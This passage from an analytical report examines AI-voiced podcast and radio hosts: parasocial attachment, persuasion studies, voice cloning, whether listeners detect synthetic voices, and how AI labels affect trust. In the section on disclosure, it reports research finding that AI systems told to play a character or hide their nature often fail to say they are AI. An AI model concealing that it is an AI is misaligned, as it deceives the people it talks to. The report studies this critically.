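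The participants found podcasts engaging and easy to follow but hard to check, and 58% preferred having both formats, while 24% wanted only the podcast. *PAIGE* (2025) describes an experiment in which 180 American college students either read textbook chapters or listened to AI podcasts made from them. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the students found the podcasts more engaging than the chapters, and podcasts tailored to the individual student improved retention in some subjects. Better retention doesn't necessarily mean that the students believed what they heard.

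Neither Delft experiment can show that listeners believed the AI hosts more than they would have believed other voices, because no participants heard a human presenter or a flat computer voice read the same scripts. The researchers also paid a bonus for correct answers about the content, so participants probably listened more carefully than people who listen while making dinner, and were perhaps less swayed by friendly voices.

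### Assistants and friends

People can form more than one kind of bond with an AI. *The Parasocial Paradox* (Webster, 2025) summarises research from Changsha, China, titled *An Assistant or A Friend?*, which found that people who saw an AI as an assistant thought it highly competent but not especially warm, while those who saw it as a friend thought it warmer but less competent. Warmth and competence both improved consumers' attitudes.

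If the same is true of AI hosts, friendliness has a drawback, because competence is close to expertise, one of the two parts of source credibility. A host that feels like a friend could be better company than one that sounds like an accountant, but less convincing about the hospital's four million pound loss. Banter might then help most with claims that need no expertise, such as the claim that the closure is nothing to get upset about.

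Webster concludes that AI versions of hosts could read advertisements successfully if they matched the bond each show already has with its audience. The voice would need to be warm for a true crime show and competent for a technology show. This is a reasonable guess, but Webster is a partner at Sounds Profitable, the podcast industry's trade association, and is extrapolating from research on how people relate to AI in general. Webster also says that AI can't create a relationship with an audience from scratch, but nothing in the research as Webster describes it shows that. Whether listeners can bond with an unfamiliar AI host is therefore still an open question, and it is the most important one about such hosts.

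### A month of talking to a chatbot

Attachment takes time to develop, but most experiments last less than an hour. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice, which had a more expressive tone and gave more emotional replies. One outcome was emotional dependence, which covers feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it.

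The engaging voice was associated with the least dependence. With time spent held constant, people who used it ended up slightly less dependent than people who used text (a coefficient of −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5), as did people who used the neutral voice (−0.07). Text users also revealed more about themselves, perhaps because typing is more private than talking aloud.

However, comparing people at equal usage times may make the voices look better than they were. People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.35 with text, and those who spent longer tended to become more dependent. If an engaging voice keeps people talking and the extra talking makes them dependent, the comparison misses that part of the voice's effect. But people who are becoming dependent probably talk for longer, so the extra time may be a result of dependence.

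People who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it at the end of the study. Fang and colleagues measured both at the same time, so either could have caused the other. Strong dependence was unusual, since the average score after the first week was only 1.45. The companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that among people who started out highly dependent, dependence fell more with the engaging voice than with text.

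Some of this carries over to a host who only talks. An expressive tone doesn't require a reply, so if it doesn't make people dependent on a chatbot, it probably won't make them dependent on a podcast, although the engaging voice also differed in what it said. The link with time might carry over too, and people can easily listen to podcasts for far longer than six minutes a day. But listeners don't confide in a recording, and it can't respond to them with disclosures of its own.

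Another difference, Banks points out, is that relationships with chatbots take effort. People learn how to talk to the chatbot, work through problems with it and sometimes feel responsible for keeping the relationship going. A podcast listener doesn't have to do any of this. Horton and Wohl described the parasocial bond as "growth without development". A listener can grow fonder of a host over a hundred episodes, but the two can't adjust to each other.

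AI hosts could also persuade listeners who aren't emotionally dependent on them. Kate Smith's listeners didn't need to feel lost without her to buy war bonds. Listeners could believe an AI host somewhat more just because it was good company, even if none of them scored above 1 on Fang and colleagues' emotional dependence scale.

The chatbot findings apply better to hosts that take questions. Adopter Media's *Inside Amazon's Hear the Highlights* describes two synthetic hosts who discuss products in Amazon's shopping app. Shoppers can now interrupt by voice or text, and the hosts answer before resuming their discussion.

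### AI creators and cloned voices

Social media posts are more like podcasts than chatbots are, because they normally go one way. MediaCat's *Study: Women bond with AI and human creators in the same way* reports an experiment that compared how women responded to AI and human creators. At the end, the researchers told participants they had seen the creator's last post and asked how they felt. They found no significant difference in the intensity of this "breakup" between AI and human creators.

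The result suggests that audiences can warm to a creator that isn't human. But an experiment gives people little time to form a relationship, so the reactions may have been similar because nobody had become very attached. The researchers included only women, partly because people tend to bond with media figures of their own gender, and men might respond differently.

Cloning a familiar voice could let a producer skip slowly building a bond with listeners. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (Kuch, van Lier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's impressions of someone carry over to a character with that person's voice. Participants first rated the real person from memory. They then rated an animated character twice, once with a clone of the familiar voice and once with a clone of a stranger's. If impressions carry over, the character's ratings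 should be closer to the person's when it has the familiar voice.

In a small first study, 17 students heard a clone of their lecturer. The familiar voice brought the ratings closer on likability and agreeableness, but not on competence or the other personality traits. The second study used 65 people who followed one of two online creators, and neither of those effects reappeared. The only significant result was for extraversion, and even that was weak. With eight outcomes and a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

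1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

if the outcomes are independent. The familiar voice had no significant effect on trust, likability or competence.

Many participants recognised the voice but often pointed out how it differed from the original. People who know a voice well are good at noticing when its rhythm or accent is slightly off. The fans whom a perfect clone would most easily persuade may therefore also be the most likely to notice the flaws in an imperfect one.

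These studies are only mildly reassuring about cloned hosts. In the second study, the character recited trivia for about 43 seconds, which gave the creator's personality little chance to come through. Participants also complained about the character's stiff face, whichever voice it used. "AI Ashley", the Portland radio clone, had no animated face and aired on the real Ashley's station. Kuch and colleagues themselves cite audio-only research in which familiar voices stayed persuasive in emotional situations despite technical flaws.

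### What people say about AI hosts

In surveys, most people say they dislike the idea of an AI host. Edison Research asked weekly podcast listeners in early 2026 how they would feel if their favourite host started using an AI-generated version to present the show. According to TALKERS's *Edison: Listeners Would Feel “Deceived” by AI Host* (2026), 66% reacted negatively. About a third said they would feel deceived, about a third upset and 28% betrayed, while 14% said they would be impressed.

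These answers are about losing a human presenter. Listeners who have spent years with a presenter can feel betrayed when an AI takes over, because they thought they were getting that person's company. Net Influencer reports that nearly half of the people who had contributed money to a podcast wanted to support the person behind it. Replacing that person with an AI removes that reason to contribute, however good the AI sounds.

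A new AI host doesn't replace anyone the listener cares about. Someone who wants to know why the hospital is closing may be content with any clear voice. If listeners don't realise that the host is artificial, their opinion of AI hosts can't put them off. We can therefore learn a good deal from the Edison question about how fans would receive a clone of their favourite presenter, but little about how people would receive the two unfamiliar voices in an Audio Overview.

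When Sounds Profitable first asked Americans whether they would try a new podcast with an AI voice, a sizeable share didn't reject the idea, according to its *How Do Humans Feel About AI Voices In Podcasting?* (2025). It then asked podcast consumers how they would react to learning that a *favourite* show used AI voices. More than twice as many said they would be less likely to keep listening as said they would be more likely, although a large group didn't much care. The two questions went to different groups, so the answers aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that people mind AI voices more when they already have a bond.

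The most recent survey, Podnews' *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (2026), asked 5,473 American adults about AI-generated podcast hosts in general. Of the respondents, 22% found such hosts acceptable and 51% found them unacceptable. Acceptance was lowest, at 11%, among people who had never consumed a podcast. It was 29% among monthly consumers and 56% among the small group of podcast consumers who use chatbots to find their next show.

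Some of the strongest opposition to AI hosts comes from people who wouldn't be listening anyway. A show doesn't need to appeal to most people, and 22% of American adults is tens of millions of people. But acceptance is different from trust. A listener may object to AI hosts because human presenters are losing work, and still believe what one says about the hospital.

Most people answering such questions also have to imagine the experience. Edison Research's *Is AI the Newest Talent in Podcast Narration?* (2025) found that 22% of weekly podcast consumers in the United States had ever listened to a podcast with an AI narrator. The true figure could be higher, since some may have heard one without realizing it.

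In studies described in University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026), 88% of consumers said they preferred music made by humans. Yet within a minute of listening, people rated an AI-generated song as highly as the same song labelled "human-made", though they were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it. Podcast listeners might behave the same way, enjoying an AI host in private while saying in surveys that they disapprove. But listeners usually don't have to decide whether to believe a song, and they may be more careful about who is speaking when they want information.

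The best-known public reaction to openly artificial presenters is similarly hard to interpret, because people could also have been objecting to other things the station did. OFF Radio Kraków had recently parted with human presenters when it put its AI ones on the air, and it also broadcast an invented interview with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012. Mateusz Demski, a former presenter, published an open letter of protest, thousands of people signed a petition, and the station ended the experiment after about a week.

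Listeners may have objected to at least three things: the departure of people they knew, the use of a dead poet's voice, and the AI presenters themselves. Many petition signers may never have heard the programmes. The episode shows that a public station can face a serious backlash for appearing to replace its staff with software, but not whether people who kept listening would have come to like or believe the new presenters.

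### Testing the bond and the belief together

The Delft experiments measured persuasion after one sitting, but not listeners' bond with the host. Fang and colleagues tracked attachment for a month, but they studied a chatbot that replied to users, and they didn't test whether attachment changed anyone's opinions. To find out whether attachment makes listeners easier to persuade, researchers would need to follow them over many episodes, measure how attached they became, and then try to persuade them.

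Such a trial could send people two episodes a week for three months, on subjects unrelated to the test. One group would hear an AI host and another would hear a human presenter read the same scripts. The researchers would ask listeners separately whether they liked, trusted and felt noticed by the host. In the final week, everybody would hear the case for closing the hospital. Half of each group, chosen at random, would hear it from their usual host and the other half from an unfamiliar voice of the same kind.

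The difference between those halves would show how much three months with the host added to the argument's effect. Comparing the AI and human groups would show whether a bond with an AI host added as much as a bond with a human one. To test whether listeners trusted the host too much, the researchers could also give some of them the correct figure for the hospital's losses and others an inflated one, which they would correct afterwards. If familiarity made people accept the inflated figure as readily as the correct one, they would be trusting the host more than its accuracy justified.

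The trial would have to be large. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups is

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

A study would need 1,600 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about what Chmel and colleagues found for policy views after people had followed human creators for several months. The second Delft study had 483 people spread over twelve combinations of order, slant and level of controversy.

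Keeping participants listening would be harder still. If the researchers paid them, some would sit through a host they would normally have abandoned after one episode, and the average bond would be weaker than among real fans. Without payment, mostly the people who liked the host best would remain at the end. Comparing only those people would bring back the selection problem that makes Joe Rogan's influence hard to measure, so the researchers would have to analyze everyone they originally assigned, even those who stopped listening in the first week.

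## Whether listeners can tell, and what a label changes

In listening tests published in 2026, people struggled to tell synthetic voices from human ones, but were fairly confident that they could. With a label, listeners would know that a host is AI, and those who dislike AI hosts could avoid them. Labels also often reduce trust in the speaker somewhat, but they may not make the message any less persuasive.

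### Telling a synthetic voice from a human one

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can recognise synthetic voices in scam calls. In the study, 22 Americans listened to 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds each. Half were recordings of people, and half were synthetic voices reading the same scripts. Participants could answer "human", "AI" or "unsure", and were right 37.5% of the time.

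The researchers describe this as worse than chance, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who said "unsure" a quarter of the time and flipped a coin for the rest would also average 37.5%. A fairer measure is sensitivity, which compares how often people call synthetic clips AI with how often they call human clips AI:

sensitivity = z(share of synthetic clips called AI) − z(share of human clips called AI)

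Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. A score of zero means people say "AI" equally often for both kinds of clip. The average score was about zero, so participants did about as well as they would have by guessing.

Listeners relied heavily on "um"s, pauses and emotion as signs that a voice was human. One explained, "You can hear the person pausing." But the researchers had written the same "um"s into the scripts for the human and AI voices, so the "um"s couldn't help anyone tell the two apart. Fans of comedy podcasts make a similar inference when they take a host's rambling as proof of sincerity.

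Participants were also suspicious of voices that sounded too smooth or too crisp, so trained presenters with good microphones may be mistaken for AI. For five of the eight human recordings, the most common answer was "AI". Security training didn't seem to help much. The nine participants who had taken some got 6.4 clips right on average, compared with 6.0 for the whole group.

In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 Americans listened to 20 clips with background noise and marked any parts that sounded artificial. Five clips were human, five were synthetic and ten mixed the two. People marked only 8.3% of the speech in the fully synthetic clips, although their average confidence across all the clips was 71.5%.

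The 8.3% figure understates how well listeners did. Participants could mark a suspicious moment with a single flag, which counted for less than one second of a clip lasting more than ten. The majority verdict was "partly synthetic" for all five synthetic clips and "authentic" for four of the five human clips. Listeners also gave the synthetic speech the lowest quality ratings. So they noticed something odd but underestimated how much of the clip was fake.

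Earlier studies found somewhat better detection. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a large online experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. In another study, people hearing clones from a commercial system correctly judged whether a voice was AI about 60% of the time. They thought the clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. The studies used different voices and tasks, so these figures can't show how fast detection is getting worse. But speech generators have improved, and *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) calls the recent gain in naturalness a step change.

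All these listeners knew that some of the voices might be fake, and they were paid to concentrate. Of the 152 people who attempted Erscoi and Kinnunen's study, only 50 passed the checks on attention and effort. Someone half-listening to an episode about the hospital while cooking would probably do worse than any of them. But a podcast gives its audience more clues than a 15-second clip. Regular listeners may notice repeated stock phrases or an unexplained third voice, and anyone who has used NotebookLM may recognise its two default hosts.

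Even a listener with a fairly good ear would often mistake human hosts for AI. Suppose 50 of 1,000 podcasts have AI hosts, and a listener suspects 73% of those but also 27% of the human-hosted ones. The listener would suspect about 37 AI-hosted shows and 257 human-hosted ones, so about seven in eight of the suspected shows would have human hosts.

### Six months of Thy

The best-known case of an undisclosed AI presenter came to light mainly because there was so little public record of her. *Workdays with Thy* ran for four hours every weekday on CADA, a Sydney youth music station owned by the Australian Radio Network (ARN). In April 2025, after a tip-off, the writer Stephanie Coombes asked in The Carpet's *Meet Thy* whether the presenter existed. She found no surname, biography or social media accounts for Thy, and no announcement in the trade press, where radio stations announce almost everything.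 The only photograph of Thy appeared on company websites.

Coombes then listened to old broadcasts. The voice had introduced an "old school" song on two different days, and when she layered the recordings, the words sounded identical.

ARN had used the voice for six months without telling its audience, according to The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months*. The newspaper describes listeners questioning Thy's identity, but the one it names, Coombes, was not a typical listener, since Unmade's media newsletter *BotW* identifies Coombes as ARN's former director of podcast content.

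Thy's half-year on air is weak evidence that an AI host can fool a city, because Thy barely spoke. On the Friday when Coombes tuned in, she heard no presenter. In the earlier shows, a "rather mechanical-sounding" voice announced some songs shortly before the hour and never gave its name. This gave listeners little to detect as artificial and even less to bond with, although an ARN project leader wrote that Thy had real fans.

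It is still unclear how much of Thy was AI. RadioInfo, a trade site, reported that Thy was the real name of a woman in ARN's finance department, that the station had cloned her voice, and that AI also generated the script. In The Carpet's *Radio's Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, Coombes wrote that a person had to type out every sentence. A source also told Coombes that the woman in the photograph goes by a different name. If a person did type every sentence, Thy was a cloned voice reading a human script, and a notice that read only "AI presenter" would have misled listeners.

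The exposure doesn't seem to have driven the audience away. WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reported 14,000 additional listeners in a survey that closed before the news broke. ARN responded to the criticism by saying the trial had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring". Seven months later the clone was still on air. WorldDAB's *New heights for CADA in Sydney* (2025) put the station's audience at 151,000 and reported more listening to Thy's shows. But people presumably tune in to a music station for the music, so this is weak evidence that they trusted the presenter.

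### A podcast with the wrong host

WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works* describes a podcast that Academia.edu, a commercial site for sharing research, made about a scholarly article on the influence of law professors. The site emailed the article's author to say that the podcast was AI-generated, but the audio contained no such notice for listeners. It named the host as Richard Price, the company's chief executive.

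The article had recommended sharing research on social media. The podcast repeated this advice and added Academia.edu as an example, with a joke about it being a little plug. A listener could easily have thought that the author had recommended the site.

The notice went only to the person least likely to need it, since she could compare the podcast with her own article. A spoken AI label would have corrected the impression that Price was the presenter, but it wouldn't have disclosed that the company had inserted an advertisement for itself.

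### Recognition, trust and persuasion

If the hospital episode opened with the words "AI wrote and voiced this programme," a listener could understand this, think less of the programme, and still end up in favour of closing the hospital. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether a label helps people recognise the content as AI, whether it lowers their trust in the speaker, and whether it makes the message less persuasive.

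The evidence on trust is the strongest. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann reported 13 experiments on the effects of disclosing AI use. Verdict puts the total sample at over 5,000 people, while *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in book reviews, gives more than 3,000. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

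The loss was similar whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and smaller but still present among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann trace it to legitimacy: people thought that using AI was a less proper way to do the job. That explanation fits a professor who is supposed to read the essays, but it applies less clearly to an AI host, which is not a person taking a shortcut. The closest equivalent to the professor is the station or producer, so these experiments are better evidence of how a label would affect ARN's reputation than of whether listeners would believe Thy.

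Readers can also judge a text separately from its creator. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes an experiment on written content in which an AI label didn't change how much people trusted the text's quality, but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working.

News experiments, which also used text, found that labels can lower belief in the content. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a nationally representative sample of British adults. The label made a text seem less accurate but had little effect on the three other outcomes. Whether the text was one-sided or balanced also made no significant difference, so the label apparently didn't make people warier of propaganda than of a fair summary, as a label ideally would.

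An AI label may not help people separate true claims from false ones either. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes earlier research in which AI labels made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. People apparently took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work. A label like that could make listeners doubt the correct figure for the hospital's losses as much as an invented one.

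The same paper's own experiment, with 40 readers, was more encouraging. Trust fell only when the notice described the use of AI in detail, but readers checked sources more often after both short and detailed notices. If that holds up in larger samples, a short label might get people to check sources without lowering their trust. But a reader can check a source with one click, whereas a driver listening to a podcast would have to remember the claim until they got home.

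*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment on persuasion, which used written messages. According to Hebbel-Seeger's summary in *Voices of Authority?!* (2026), the labels changed who people thought had written the messages but didn't make the messages less persuasive.

This is compatible with a loss of trust. Someone who learns that software wrote the case for closing the hospital still has to decide what to make of a four million pound loss. If an argument persuades people mainly through its facts, as political chatbots' arguments seem to, trusting its author less may not make it much less persuasive.

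A friendly host might also persuade people through its company, and a label could weaken that part of its influence while leaving the arguments alone. That would be close to ideal, since it would mainly remove the excess belief. Gallegos and colleagues' result can't settle whether this happens, because a written message has little company to lose. A better test would present the same episode as audio and as a transcript, each with and without a label, and calculate:

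effect on company = (persuasion by unlabelled audio − persuasion by labelled audio) − (persuasion by unlabelled text − persuasion by labelled text)

A positive result would mean that the label removed some influence that only the audio had. The experiment would estimate a difference between two differences, which takes about four times as many people in total as estimating one difference of the same size.

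### A direct test with AI podcast hosts

Hebbel-Seeger's experiment comes closest to the subject of this report because it used two NotebookLM hosts. Sixty people listened online at the end of 2025 to the same episode, which lasted about five and a half minutes and discussed AI-generated videos in higher education. The survey software randomly selected some of them to be told beforehand that AI had made the episode. The others were told nothing about its origin, and Hebbel-Seeger expected them to assume that humans had made it.

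Participants then answered on a five-point scale. The averages were:

| Measure | Told it was AI | Told nothing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts' trustworthiness | 3.11 | 2.68 | 0.134 |
| Hosts' expertise | 3.43 | 3.14 | 0.244 |
| Confidence that the content is accurate | 3.00 | 2.57 | 0.084 |
| Need to check the facts | 2.00 | 2.57 | 0.038 |

Hebbel-Seeger concludes that people who knew about the AI felt less need to check the facts and tended to find the hosts more trustworthy and expert. If this holds, it is surprising, because disclosure usually lowers trust. Hebbel-Seeger suggests that young, educated people who use AI a lot may regard it as competent.

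But the note under the results gives the scale as 1 for "fully agree" and 5 for "fully disagree". On that scale, the averages mean the opposite. People who knew about the AI would have felt more need to check the facts, and would have found the hosts less trustworthy, less expert and less accurate. Either the note or the conclusion is wrong, and the paper doesn't reproduce the questionnaire, so the direction of the effect is unclear. The reversed reading would agree better with Schilke and Reimann's experiments, but that isn't enough reason to choose it. Hebbel-Seeger had predicted the surprising result.

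The effect might not be real in either direction. Only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant, and Hebbel-Seeger didn't correct for having made four. A standard correction divides the usual threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 ÷ 4 = 0.0125

The p-value of 0.038 is well above that. Hebbel-Seeger accepts that the finding could be due to chance and calls it tentative.

The participants also came from the personal networks of student assistants, and 52 of the 60 rated their familiarity with generative AI as high or very high. Some of those who received no information may have recognised the NotebookLM voices, which would have made the two groups more alike. Nobody measured whether the episode changed anyone's opinion, so the study can't show how a label affects an AI host's persuasiveness.

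### Why audio is hard to label

A written label can stay next to an article while someone reads it. Podcast producers tend to put labels in the show notes, the text that accompanies an episode in an app. But most people listen in the background, as Hebbel-Seeger points out, and someone whose phone is in another room won't read the show notes.

A spoken notice at the start reaches people who play an episode from the beginning. It misses those who skip the introduction and most of those who switch on a radio halfway through. Suppose a station reads its notice at the top of every hour, and a listener tunes in at a random moment and stays for 20 minutes. The chance of hearing it is

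20 ÷ 60 = one in three.

A notice read every ten minutes would reach almost everyone who stays that long. But someone who kept a four-hour show like Thy's on all week would hear it 120 times. This would be irritating, and people stop noticing warnings they hear constantly. Even with a notice every ten minutes, a one-minute clip shared on social media would contain it only about one time in ten.

A producer could avoid much of this by putting the notice in the host's name. Radio presenters routinely say their own names, so the repetition wouldn't sound strange. "AI Ashley", the Portland clone, identified itself as artificial whenever it gave its full name, and a clip would have a reasonable chance of including the notice. The drawback is that listeners may soon hear "AI" as another part of the name.

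These comparisons rest on arithmetic and common sense, but researchers could test them. Die Medienanstalten, the German media regulators, studied advertising labels in podcasts with a representative sample in *Transparenz-Check zur Werbekennzeichnung in Podcasts*. In a similar study, researchers could randomly assign people an opening notice, a repeated notice or an AI host's name, and ask them a day later who had presented the show.

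Another approach is for the AI to say what it is when someone asks. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for conversational systems. An AI could play a role, such as a maths tutor or a girlfriend, but would have to give a clear answer to "Are you a human?" This doesn't interrupt people who already know. It also doesn't depend on a broadcaster remembering to add a notice, because the developer builds the behaviour into the model.

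Gausen and colleagues tested how often AI systems disclose that they are AI, using 7,000 text interactions and 42,000 voice test cases. The systems often disclosed it under ordinary instructions, such as to be a helpful assistant, but much less often when told to play a character, such as a woman called Jane. When told to hide it, they almost never disclosed it in some cases. The results varied between developers, and between text and voice.

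This is a problem for AI hosts because a presenter with a name and a personality is a character. The obvious way to build an interactive host is to instruct a model to play that character, and this kind of instruction makes disclosure less likely. Most AI hosts can't take questions. When one can, the listener still has to suspect something before asking, and the listening tests suggest that many wouldn't.

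### What happens to shows without a label

If some shows carry an AI label, listeners may trust unlabelled shows more. Researchers call this the implied truth effect and found it with warnings about disputed claims. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recounts that when only some items carried a warning, people found the rest more credible. The effect persisted even after researchers explained how the labelling worked.

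Part of this inference is reasonable. Suppose an app has 100 podcasts, 30 of them with AI hosts. Without labels, the chance that a randomly chosen show has an AI host is 30%. If 20 of the 30 carry a label, only ten of the 80 unlabelled shows have AI hosts, so the chance for an unlabelled show falls to 12.5%, and listeners are right to be less suspicious of it. But the ten unlabelled AI shows also benefit from this lower suspicion, and their producers probably include those with the most to hide.

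Listeners make a worse mistake if they assume that what a probably human speaker says is probably true. A missing AI label is some evidence about who is speaking, but almost no evidence about the hospital's accounts. The missing label could still make people less careful. In a randomly chosen half of their trials, Erscoi and Kinnunen added a notice that the clip came from a verified source. Participants spent about 32 seconds less on those clips, although the notice had no significant effect on how much synthetic speech they found. The notice was an explicit reassurance, so a missing AI label would presumably have a weaker effect.

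Labeling content as AI-generated may also reduce trust most when it appears alongside human content. In an experiment by Jakesch and others, which both the face study and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cite, people read Airbnb profiles that humans had written. Believing that an AI had written a profile lowered trust only among people who thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Podcast apps contain such a mix, so the first shows to label themselves could lose listeners to shows that don't.

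Schilke and Reimann found that being exposed by someone else costs even more trust than disclosing, which gives producers a reason to be honest. But that reason depends on the chance of exposure. If disclosure costs an amount D, exposure costs E, and the chance of exposure is p, then staying silent costs less on average whenever

p < D ÷ E.

If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a producer who cares only about trust won't disclose unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. Listeners who can't identify a synthetic voice won't raise that chance much. It took a tip-off and a former executive to expose Thy, and the station's audience grew afterwards. This is a fair argument for compulsory labels, though they would still have to contain useful information.

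### Who paid, and why

Listeners mostly need to know who produced a programme and why, but a "Made by AI" label describes only how it was produced. Like Google's watermark, the label would be the same on a fair account of the hospital closure and on a developer's pitch for the site, so a listener who distrusted AI would discount both equally.

The label may also fail to alert listeners that someone is trying to persuade them, since software has no obvious motive. Knowing that a company had made the Academia.edu podcast to promote its own platform would have helped listeners more than knowing that the voice was synthetic.

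Research on social media posts supports labels that say more than "AI". *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labels about AI origin and labels about potential harm both reduced belief in misleading posts. Origin labels alone had little effect on people's intention to engage with the posts, and labels that mentioned harm were better suited to discouraging sharing. But no producer will warn listeners that its own programme is misleading, so a platform or an independent checker would have to add a harm label.

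The stated reason for using AI matters too. In another study described in *Unspectacular Feed*, people responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money. But producers can choose a flattering reason. A station could say it uses AI hosts to cover more local news without mentioning that it has just dismissed its reporters.

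Sources and funding are easier to check than motives. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* mentions research in which readers trusted AI-labelled articles less, even though they rated them as accurate and fair, and in which listing the sources reduced the loss of trust. Honest producers could therefore benefit from a fuller notice. One such as "Software wrote and read this episode, and a developer bidding for the hospital site paid for it" takes about seven seconds to read aloud.

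## What cheap production does and does not make possible

A missing label does no harm on an episode that nobody plays, and software now turns out a great many of those. In 2026 the trade newsletter Podnews reported that new podcasts from AI had come to outnumber new ones from humans. How much this matters depends on how many people listen, how far they move and how long the change lasts:

total influence = people reached × average effect per listener × share of the effect that lasts

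Suppose 100,000 people hear an AI host argue for closing the hospital, support among them rises by 2 percentage points, and 40% of that rise remains a month later. After that month, 800 more people (100,000 × 0.02 × 0.4) support closure than would have otherwise.

AI mostly increases the number of episodes, which isn't a term in the formula. Extra episodes can raise the first term by giving people more chances to come across one, but people still have limited time to listen. AI may also raise the other two terms. Political chatbots can match or outperform human persuaders, and a daily show could renew an effect before it fades. But a podcaster has to attract listeners, whereas researchers recruited the participants for the persuasion experiments.

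### Thousands of episodes, few listeners

Beatline Sports is a network whose maker wants a podcast for every sports team in the world. It puts out more than 2,000 AI-hosted episodes a day, according to Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026), and none of them disclose the AI. Together they run to over a hundred hours, so the average episode lasts about three minutes. The network apparently had 158,208 downloads in 30 days. If the output held up all month, that comes to

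158,208 ÷ (2,000 × 30) ≈ 2.6 downloads per new episode.

The figure for new episodes is probably lower, because downloads of older episodes count towards the total. It would be higher if the maker reached 2,000 a day only towards the end of the month. Downloads also exceed listens, because podcast apps fetch many episodes that users never play.

The cost is less certain. Podnews gives an apparent figure of 5 cents, but it is unclear whether that is per episode and whether it includes hosting and the maker's time. At 5 cents an episode, a month's episodes would cost about $3,000. Suppose, generously, that all of them argued for closing the hospital, that each download was a different person who listened to the end, and that these listeners' opinions shifted as much as in the example above. The month would produce about 1,270 extra supporters, at a little over $2 each. A campaign might consider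 that a bargain, but making ten times as many episodes wouldn't bring ten times as many supporters, because the new episodes would mostly compete with the old ones for the same people.

Inception Point AI, the network making 3,000 episodes a week in late 2025, looked more successful. TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* reported 12 million lifetime downloads and at least 175,000 episodes, or about 69 downloads per episode. Those downloads built up over a couple of years, so the figure isn't comparable with Beatline's 2.6 for a single month. The company had eight employees and more than 120 AI personalities, which announced at the start of each episode that they were AI. It said that each episode cost $1 to make and that 20 listeners were enough to turn a profit.

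On those numbers, the average episode should have paid for itself several times over. But an average of 69 could come from a few popular episodes and a very large number that hardly anyone heard. The network once listed 4,749 shows, according to Indicator's *This podcast company went all in on AI. It shows*. By September 2026 only 300 were active and the company had stopped trying to make money from them, according to Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026). It had also renamed itself Liquid Studios. The chief executive, Jeanine Wright, said some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention" but insisted that the catalogue was never a stunt.

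Music has a similar gap between supply and listening. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which is more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks get only 1–3% of streams (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still holds, genuine plays of AI tracks could be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

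AI music's low share of listening doesn't show that people reject it when they hear it. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share to Deezer keeping the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations. A low share can also be spread over many people. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reported that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data put the share who did have some at 57%. One track is presumably enough to count, so the 57% measures how many people AI music reaches, not how much of it they hear.

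### A show that did find listeners

*The Epstein Files* is the main counterexample. Adam Levy, who had run a cryptocurrency newsletter and podcast, built it in a weekend in early 2026. Two AI hosts discuss the millions of documents that the American government released about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, often in several episodes a day. In March, the show topped the Associated Press list of new American shows on Apple Podcasts (WTOP, *Apple Podcasts*, 2026). By May it had passed 2.8 million downloads, according to Guzman's *One of the Top Podcasts of the Year Is Entirely AI Generated* (2026).

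The download figures seem to come from Levy, and Guzman's article is friendly to the project, but the chart position suggests that the show had a large audience. The Critic's *AI podcasts give me the creeps* puts the number of episodes at nearly 200, which would mean somewhat over 10,000 downloads per episode. That is thousands of times Beatline's figure, even though both producers used cheap software.

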